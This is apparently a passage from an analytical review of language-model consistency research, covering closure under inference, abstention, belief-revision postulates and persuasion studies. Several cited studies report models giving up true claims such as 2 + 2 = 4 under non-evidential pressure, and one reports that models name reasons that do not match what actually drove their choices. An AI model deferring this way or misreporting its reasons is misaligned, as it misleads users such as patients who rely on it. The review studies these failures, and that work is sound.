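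In that category, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort got 119 of 250 questions wrong. Every wrong answer was "Cannot be determined", so none of the 40 families it failed there contains a contradiction. An auditor who took the finite view would pass all 40, which would raise the overall score from 86.6% to 98.0%. For GPT-5.4 without extra reasoning, the same correction adds only four families and gives 87.7%. Applying the correction to abstentions in the other categories would raise both scores further. So extra reasoning either made no difference to GPT-5.4's consistency or removed most of its failures, depending on whether a mistaken abstention counts as a failure.

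Gu and Chen's measure is also stricter than consistency because it requires the answers to be correct. A model that answered all five versions as if cats were reptiles would be perfectly consistent but would still fail.

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 493 sets of related questions. The best model, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets. The sets average just under four questions. If a set passes only when every answer is right, a model that was 83% accurate and made its mistakes independently would pass about 49% of the sets. Ordinary errors could then account for nearly all of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

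The tests differ in what they count against a model:

| Test | What counts as a failure | A mistaken "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* | Affirming the premises and denying the conclusion | The abstract does not say |
| Salla and colleagues | Commitments that cannot all be true | Passes the consistency test, but lowers a separate accuracy score |
| Gu and Chen | Any wrong answer in a family of five | Counts as inconsistency |
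| *When Corrective Hints Hurt* | Any answer that differs from what the record implies | Counts as an error, in a category of its own |

These differences may help explain why published scores vary so much. *LogiConBench* reports that the best models score above 95% on earlier consistency benchmarks, but on the hardest of its own tasks, the best of the 14 models that Chen et al. tested was exactly right 34% of the time. No model in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* reached 50%. The newest models tested include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both available by April 2026, so these failure rates may not hold for the models of late 2026.

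### Credences that ignore silence

An auditor who can see a model's next-token probabilities can extract a credence instead of an answer. *Are language models rational?* proposes a method called the Minimal Assent Connection. The auditor asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the replies that express assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". This total is as(p), and the total for replies that express dissent is ds(p). The model's credence in p is then:

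cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

The paper suggests that using only the replies "yes" and "no" may be a good enough approximation in practice. The formula excludes all other replies, because a model may avoid a question for reasons unrelated to what it believes. For example, it may say that as an AI language model it can't address the issue. The formula also excludes replies such as "I am quite sure that p", so that researchers can separately test whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credences. The method does not work for a model that lies.

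Suppose a chatbot is asked whether the clinic is closed at 6 pm on 3 July. It answers yes with probability 0.30, answers no with probability 0.10, and gives some other reply with probability 0.60. Its credence that the clinic is closed is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. A second chatbot that answers yes with probability 0.75 and no with probability 0.25 has the same credence, even though it always gives the patient an answer and the first usually doesn't.

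Ignoring the other 60% of replies is reasonable if the developer has trained the chatbot not to discuss opening hours. But if those replies are "I don't know" and the chatbot has affirmed both premises, ignoring them means missing a closure gap. An auditor can avoid this by reporting as(p) + ds(p) next to the credence. The sum is 0.40 for the first chatbot and 1.00 for the second.

Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, use a related score. They ask about a statement φ and its negation ¬φ separately, and add the probabilities that the model gives to each:

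c(φ) = p(φ) + p(¬φ)

The test uses the probability a model gives to the premises proving a statement and the probability it gives to their refuting it. Both can correctly be low when the premises leave the matter open. If a model gives 0.05 to each, the sum is 0.10, and it avoids contradiction by committing to almost nothing. If it gives 0.9 and 0.8, the sum is 1.7, and it has in effect affirmed both sides. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give a usable answer.

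Mohammad and Hasan tested four open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 204 problems from FOLIO, a collection of short logic exercises. Qwen2.5-3B had almost no contradictions, with an average violation of 0.025, but it answered only 15 problems (7.4%). TinyLlama-1.1B answered 162 (79.4%) and violated the negation rule on every example. A ranking by coherence alone would put Qwen2.5-3B first despite how few problems it answered. *Commitment-Aware Axiomatic Coherence* reports about the same test on FOLIO, also with four open models, and finds the same trade-off between coherence and coverage, the share of problems answered.

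Some of the abstentions were correct, because FOLIO includes problems whose premises don't settle the answer. The results in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) imply that 69 of its 204 test problems are of this kind. If both tests used the same problems, a perfect reasoner would have a coverage of about 66%. Qwen2.5-3B abstained far too often, and TinyLlama-1.1B didn't abstain often enough.

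Larger models can abstain too much as well. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" to 41.5% of the problems that had a definite answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 72.6%. The prompts did not ask for written reasoning, so these figures don't show either model's best performance.

A model's stated probability can also misrepresent what guides its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, ask a model in one conversation how likely a patient is to have a disease, and in another what diagnosis to give. They check whether the patient's true condition helps predict the diagnosis once the stated probability is known. If it does, the model had information about the patient that its stated probability left out. Passing this check proves little, since a model that gave random probabilities and random diagnoses would also pass.

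### Other sources of apparent inconsistency

A model can give conflicting answers to the same question. If it answers yes with probability 0.7 and no with probability 0.3, two separate conversations will produce conflicting answers 42% of the time. An auditor can measure this noise by asking each question repeatedly in the same words. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a test of open-weight models, leaves such repetition to future work. Gu and Chen set the temperature to 0 for every model that allowed it, which reduces this noise but hides how close the model was to giving the other answer.

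Random variation between attempts seems to explain few of the contradictions that Salla and colleagues found. When DeepSeek-R1 answered each question once, writing out its reasoning, its commitments were consistent in 60% of the question sets. Taking the majority answer from 20 attempts at each question raised this only to 63%.

Wording is another possible cause. Gu and Chen rephrased many of their questions in a way meant to keep the logic the same. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.7% of the rephrased questions correctly, but only 72.4% of the contrapositives, which turn "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". That model clearly had more trouble with the logic than with the wording. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94.0% on the rephrased questions and 92.8% on the contrapositives, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.3% and 95.9%. The rephrasing isn't always neutral.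 One version replaces "Is the ground wet?" with "Is the ground made wet?", and the new wording arguably asks about a cause.

A mistake in the formal version of a question can create a contradiction or hide one. If the clinic does hold an evening session on Fridays, the auditor's rule is false and all three yes answers may be correct. A similar problem arises when a test doesn't make clear whether a source is complete. In one group of paired questions in *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), models answered correctly 82.4% to 100% of the time when the source was complete, but at most 27.9% of the time when it was partial. Many of them evidently treated a partial source as complete, so a "no" from such a model may reflect that false assumption.

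Salla and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how they checked their answer key. They say that solvers verified all the labels, but they describe a solver check of only 50 case files, about 13% of the total. For the rest, they relied on agreement among three human annotators. The solver agreed with the annotators in all 50 cases, but 50 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent among the other 340. For *JustLogic* (2025), researchers checked 7,000 problems with truth tables and found 28 labels that disagreed with the results.

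Salla and colleagues have the model translate each of its answers into a formula. Two people checked a sample and judged about 93% of the formulas correct. When a translation fails, the program records "unknown", which adds no commitment. This avoids false alarms, but contradictory answers can be counted as consistent if they are badly translated.

Yamin and colleagues ask for a model's probabilities and observe its actions in separate conversations, because asking people for their beliefs can influence what they do next, and a model that can see its stated probability may act to match it. New information during a conversation may also give a model good reason to change its answer, and benchmarks such as AGM-Bench test such changes directly.

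Models can fail to detect a contradiction even when the conflicting statements appear together. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested this by giving models contradictory descriptions of how objects were arranged and asking them to infer a relation or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o identified the contradiction in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%.

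### Repairing contradictory answers

A program that detects a contradiction can also try to remove it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes two early systems. BeliefBank (2021) stored a model's answers and reversed those that strongly conflicted with the others. ConCoRD (2022) generated several candidate answers to each question and chose the most consistent combination. Both used MaxSAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy as many constraints as possible when they can't all be satisfied. ConCoRD compared answers only in pairs, so it would have missed the clinic contradiction.

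Huang and colleagues aim mainly at mistaken abstentions. Their method asks a model about a hypothesis and, separately, about its negation:

1. If one answer is "true" and the other "false", the program accepts them.
2. If either answer is "unknown", the program asks that question again and tells the model to name the missing premise if it still can't decide. A definite answer on one side then settles the other.
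3. If both answers are still "unknown", the program asks two yes-or-no questions, whether the premises imply the hypothesis and whether they imply its negation. It accepts a result only if exactly one answer is yes.
4. If the two definite answers conflict, the model has to choose between them.

On the FOLIO problems, the method raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 63.7% to 68.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 42.2% to 49.0%, using between four and five queries per problem. Claude mistakenly abstained on 53.3% of the problems with definite answers, down from 72.6%. But it also gave definite answers to 21 of the 69 open problems, up from 13. The researchers used logical formulas, which are easy to negate, and the method might do worse on ordinary sentences.

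*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tests a different method with a similar name, Consistency-Guided Decoding. The method uses natural language inference, the automatic classification of whether one text implies or contradicts another, to find and repair conflicting answers. Across 17 models, it raised consistency by 6.6 percentage points on average and accuracy by 2.8.

Salla and colleagues report much larger gains from using a solver. Their program checks the model's commitments after each answer. If the new answer causes a contradiction, the solver identifies the conflicting commitments, and the program shows them to the model, which proposes a revision. The program gives priority to revisions that leave earlier answers unchanged. If two attempts fail, it drops the new commitment and records "unknown". For DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets with consistent commitments (SetCons) rose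 from 0.56 to 0.94, and the accuracy of individual answers rose from 0.80 to 0.85. The process took about one and a half times as long as asking the questions directly.

The program removes the contradictions that SetCons counts, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence than the gain in SetCons that the repairs helped. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. In a second set of results, repair raised DeepSeek-R1's SetCons from 0.62 to 0.97. A simpler version of the method, which replaces each conflicting answer with "unknown", made another 30% of the question sets consistent. With about five questions in a set, that should have raised the share of "unknown" answers by about six percentage points, but the reported increase is at most one.

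Replacing a conflicting answer with "unknown" would satisfy someone who takes the finite view, but not a defender of closure. If the earlier commitments are consistent and a new answer makes them inconsistent, the earlier commitments imply that the new answer is false, so replacing it with "unknown" always leaves a closure gap.

Suppose the chatbot says that the clinic is open at 6 pm on 3 July and that it closes at 5 pm every Friday. A patient then asks whether 3 July is a Friday. The chatbot answers yes, the solver detects the conflict, and the program changes the answer to "unknown". The chatbot's answers are now consistent, but they imply that 3 July is not a Friday, and the program has removed the only answer that could be confirmed with a calendar.

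## Whether a model's commitments survive new information and pressure

Asking whether a chatbot's commitments are closed assumes that they stay the same long enough to check, but they may change during a conversation. A patient might tell the chatbot that the clinic has extended its Friday hours to 7 pm, which is a good reason for it to change its answer. She might also keep insisting that the answer is wrong without giving a reason.

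### The AGM postulates

The standard theory of how beliefs should change comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give it the name AGM. In this theory, K * α is the result of revising a belief set K with a new statement α. Any operation that satisfies the theory's postulates counts as an AGM revision. As Baltag and colleagues explain, the theory gives no exact procedure for computing K * α.

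*AGM-Bench* tests language models using six postulates. In the examples below, the model has said that the clinic closes at 5 pm every Friday and that 3 July is a Friday.

| Postulate | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The revised set contains the new statement. | After hearing that the clinic closes at 7 pm on Fridays, the model says 7. |
| Consistency | The revised set is consistent, unless the new statement contradicts itself. | It stops saying 5. |
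| Inclusion | The revised set contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new statement together. | After hearing that the clinic has a car park, the model does not add that parking is free. |
| Vacuity | If the old beliefs don't rule out the new statement, they all stay, along with whatever now follows. | After hearing about the car park, it still says that the clinic closes at 5. |
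| Extensionality | Logically equivalent new statements have the same effect. | "The nurse and the doctor are away" changes the same answers as "the doctor and the nurse are away". |
| Preservation | Beliefs unrelated to the new statement stay, even if others have to go. | After hearing about the new Friday hours, it still says that 3 July is a Friday. |

The usual list, as in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023), has no separate Preservation postulate. It begins instead with Closure, which requires K * α to contain all its own consequences. *AGM-Bench* doesn't include Closure among its six, but closure is still present in two of the others. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) writes them as follows:

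- Inclusion: K * α ⊆ Cn(K ∪ {α})
- Vacuity: if ¬α is not in K, then Cn(K ∪ {α}) ⊆ K * α

So when the new statement is compatible with the old beliefs, the revised set has to be exactly the closure of the two together.

### What AGM-Bench found

*AGM-Bench* tested seven models on 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven usually accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradicting themselves (Consistency), but they systematically changed more than they had to, violating Inclusion and Preservation. The abstract gives no rates and names only o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025.

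The standard postulates don't require a model to keep many of its old beliefs. A chatbot would satisfy all six basic AGM postulates even if, whenever it heard something that contradicted its beliefs, it forgot everything except the new statement and its consequences. Vacuity doesn't apply when the new statement contradicts the old beliefs, and Inclusion then permits any result, because the old beliefs and the new statement together imply everything. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* calls the basic postulates "much too permissive" on their own.

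Ruling out the forgetful chatbot requires a way to tell which beliefs are unrelated to the new statement. A logically closed set doesn't help much, because if it contains p and q, it also contains "p if and only if q", which links them. A base keeps its statements separate, so it shows more clearly which ones should stay, as it did with the corrections to the pharmacy's hours.

### An inference that only one view allows

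Inclusion raises the opposite problem. Suppose a model has affirmed "if the nurse is ill, the clinic closes early". A user then says that the nurse is ill, and the model accepts this and says that the clinic closes early.

For belief sets this is correct, since q follows from the old belief and the new one. A corresponding rule for bases allows only the old statements and the new one: B * p ⊆ B ∪ {p}. The list then contains "if p then q" and p, but not q, so the model has added a member that the revision did not license. The verdict on "I don't know" changes too:

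| What the model says about q | With belief sets | With bases |
|---|---|---|
| "The clinic closes early." | Correct | Breaks Inclusion |
| "I don't know." | Breaks Vacuity, which requires q | Correct |
| "The clinic does not close early." | Breaks Inclusion and Vacuity | Breaks Inclusion |

Few people would call the first reply a mistake. Hansson's supporters can say that q is only a consequence of the base and never joins it. A transcript doesn't show which of a model's answers are only consequences, but a follow-up can. If the user says that the nurse has recovered, a model that had only derived q should withdraw it, while a model that had added q to its base could keep it.

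A test of Inclusion therefore has to specify which rule it applies. If *AGM-Bench* applied the rule for bases, some of the violations it reports could be valid inferences. If it applied the standard rule, every violation must come from a scenario where the new information was compatible with the old.

### Several revisions in a row

AGM covers only a single change, and Adam Grove's model of the theory shows why this is a limitation. The model ranks possible situations by plausibility, and an agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. After learning α, the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations where α is true. Two chatbots may both say that the clinic closes at 5, although one ranks 6 as the next most plausible time and the other ranks 7. If they learn that the clinic doesn't close at 5, the first will say 6 and the second 7. Friedman and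 Halpern point out that a revision in this model produces a new belief set but no new ranking, so it doesn't determine the next revision.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further postulates for repeated revision, which *AGM-Bench* also tests. One of them requires that a statement have no effect on the final beliefs if the next statement contradicts it. For example, a chatbot that hears that the clinic closes at 6, and then that it closes at 7, should end up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only the second statement.

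When revisions followed one another, the models in *AGM-Bench* kept information that the scenario had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning-trained models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than standard chat models, but deteriorated faster over several. A transformer has no separate store from which to delete a statement. The old text usually stays in the context window, and each time the model answers, it has to work out which parts still hold.

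Such failures can come from poor reasoning as well as poor revision. *DeltaLogic* therefore asks small models for a conclusion from one set of premises, makes a minimal change to the premises, and asks whether the conclusion still holds. We should not expect perfect revision on large problems, because AGM revision is generally coNP-complete (Almeida and Casals).

A model's answer can also shift without new information from anyone, because its own reasoning becomes part of the context. A model that corrects a wrong answer after writing out its reasoning has been inconsistent, but it has also improved. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. For example, a question might ask for an even number and offer 2, 4, 6 and 8. The model has no reason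 to abandon its first choice, so a change shows inconsistency. Among the models tested, which the abstract doesn't name, larger size alone didn't improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did. The models with that training also made more logical errors.

### Five statements that should be hard to give up

Some beliefs support so many others that people would need an extraordinary reason to abandon them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models hold on to five statements of roughly this kind: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

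Each conversation opened with a false claim, which the model rejected. The user then appealed to friendship, argued that a system trained on text can't know anything, used the model's concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. None of this was evidence about the claim. A model counted as capitulating if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the truth.

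All eight October models gave in, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the February models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship but gave in to the sceptical arguments or to criticism of how they argued.

The study doesn't show how often this happens, because Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model capitulated in any run. They also counted "I can't say whether the Earth is flat" the same as "the Earth is flat", although the first is only an abstention. They describe the procedure inconsistently, saying in one place that the conversation stops when the model capitulates and in another that it always continues for 20 turns. They conclude only that these models did not always protect these statements under these conditions, which doesn't prove that the models have no core beliefs.

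Closure doesn't explain why the models gave in. In the sceptical argument, a model concedes that it can't validate its own reasoning, the user infers that it can't reject any particular claim, and the model gives up 2 + 2 = 4. But the concession doesn't imply that 2 + 2 might be 5, so logic didn't require the model to give up the arithmetic. Even if the inference had been valid, the model could have followed Harman's advice and taken back the concession. It could also have kept the arithmetic and admitted that it had no answer to the argument. None of the models did either when they gave in.

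### Persuasion by repeated messages

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, measured how often persuasion changes models' answers. They asked six older or smaller models 1,236 yes-or-no questions, then sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, they asked the question again and took the more probable of "yes" and "no" as the model's belief. They left this check out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence later answers.

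Their robustness score is 100% minus the share of questions on which a model began with the right answer and then switched:

| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
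| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

The score overstates how well less knowledgeable models hold on to their answers, because a model that began with the wrong answer to half the questions would score at least 50% even if it gave way on all the rest. Still, most models were worst at keeping their medical answers, which matters for cases like that of the woman with the ulcer.

The researchers also trained each model on examples of its own failures. GPT-4o-mini's robustness, averaged over all the persuasion conditions, rose from 60.1% to 98.6%. Instructing the model to maintain correct answers had raised its score to 95.0% before this training. Llama 3.3-70B barely improved with training, from 13.1% to 13.7%, but reached 39.2% with the instruction. Every persuasive message in the study argued for a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answers would score 100%. The results don't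 show whether the retrained GPT-4o-mini would still accept a true correction.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The commitments a speaker should keep after a correction depend on the speaker's reasons for holding them. If a model's reports of its reasons are inaccurate, they are a poor guide to which commitments it should withdraw.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested such reports. They asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. Two drugs, for example, might differ in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each rated low, medium or high. From a model's choices in 400 problems per theme, the researchers estimated how much weight it gave each attribute:

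log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is A's lead on one attribute, and each β is that attribute's weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 1.0, and β₀ is zero. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they tie on the rest, the total is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5. Because the total is negative, the formula predicts B, and B's lead on safety is the reason.

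On 100 new problems per theme, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices, but the attribute the model named matched the formula's only 61.0% of the time. The second figure makes the models look worse than they are, because when the formula predicted the wrong option, a model that sensibly named an attribute favouring its actual choice counted as a mismatch. Such mismatches could explain up to half of the disagreement. Freedman and Toni also compared the named attribute with the one that best explained the actual choice. The two differed 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where one clearly led.

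Some of the remaining mismatches were real. When the researchers removed one attribute from the problem in 314 of them, removing the attribute that the formula identified changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the one the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time. A patient who asks a chatbot why it recommends one remedy over another will often get the true reason, but she can't rely on getting it.

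### No commitments, or weak ones

One explanation for this instability is that models have no commitments and only give answers that suit the text so far. The twenty questions game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* fits this explanation, since the model's secret target could change without any visible sign. Llama 3.2-3B's behavior also fits, since it made 82.5% of its reversals after the first persuasive message.

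The alternative, that models have commitments but give them up too easily, fits the stronger models better. When Huang and colleagues asked for a confidence score with each answer, confidence in the answers that eventually changed started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell message by message. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 withstood pressure that earlier models had not. If models had no commitments, it would be hard to explain why some answers take much longer to dislodge than others. A sceptic can reply that developers have trained models to produce text that resists pressure. To decide between these explanations, Sokol and colleagues suggest testing whether the resistance extends to kinds of pressure and subjects that the training did not cover.

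A model may also say something without adopting it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests for this with a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes its earlier claim. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth was flat, it described the horizon as an edge and said that ships fade with distance instead of dipping below it. It was drawing consequences from its new claim, although Sokol and colleagues note that it could have been reasoning from a supposition. If a model drew no such consequences, the patient would have less reason to think it had changed its mind.

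Instability doesn't cancel a commitment, though it makes keeping track of commitments less useful. An auditor can still test whether a model's commitments are closed under inference at a given moment by stopping a conversation at, say, the tenth turn, making several copies and asking one question in each. Every copy has the same weights and earlier text, and no question affects the answer to another. This can't be done with a person, who remembers the previous question. The auditor can then check whether the set of answers is closed or has gaps. More pressure may change the answers, so the auditor has to test again after it.

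### Telling revision from deference

Neither Sokol and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested people in the conversations they used with models. Sokol and colleagues rely on research suggesting that people protect their core beliefs, and predict that more people than models would keep the belief while conceding the argument. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that people resist persuasion better after repeatedly expressing an attitude, but asking models to state their confidence made them less robust, on average, in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) uses human norms for a survey given to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that prompts and long dialogues shift the models' answers. The survey norms don't show how far the same prompts and dialogues would shift people's answers.

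Human stubbornness is a doubtful standard for how firmly a model should hold its commitments. Sokol and colleagues describe people defending core beliefs by inventing explanations and rationalising, which can protect false beliefs as well as true ones.

AGM doesn't supply the missing standard either. Its success postulate requires the revised set to contain any new statement, so a chatbot that accepts a user's claim that the Earth is flat satisfies it. *AGM-Bench* rewards models for accepting new information, while Sokol and colleagues count accepting a false claim as capitulation. These standards are compatible, because a scenario's stipulated facts deserve more trust than a stranger's insistence. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* allows for such differences in trust by having an agent accept a highly credible statement, merely stop denying a less credible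 one, and ignore one that isn't credible. For example, a chatbot could accept a notice from the receptionist, stop ruling out new opening hours that a patient vaguely remembers, and ignore the claim that 2 + 2 = 5.

A model should also revise its beliefs more when the evidence is stronger. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* collected 1,084 probabilities from Llama-3.1-70B during poker games. The model's updates correlated at only about 0.06 with those that probability theory required, and they were three to six times too large. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a weaker requirement, that a model should not defer more often when it is confident of an answer than when it is unsure. A model could meet this requirement whether it generally defers often or rarely.

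Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* that some information should change a model's beliefs and some should not. Testing this requires both true and false corrections, delivered with equal insistence. If a chatbot accepts 95% of a patient's true corrections and 90% of her false ones, it is mostly deferring to her. If another accepts 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, it is responding to something other than her insistence. A test that used only true corrections would give both chatbots the same score.
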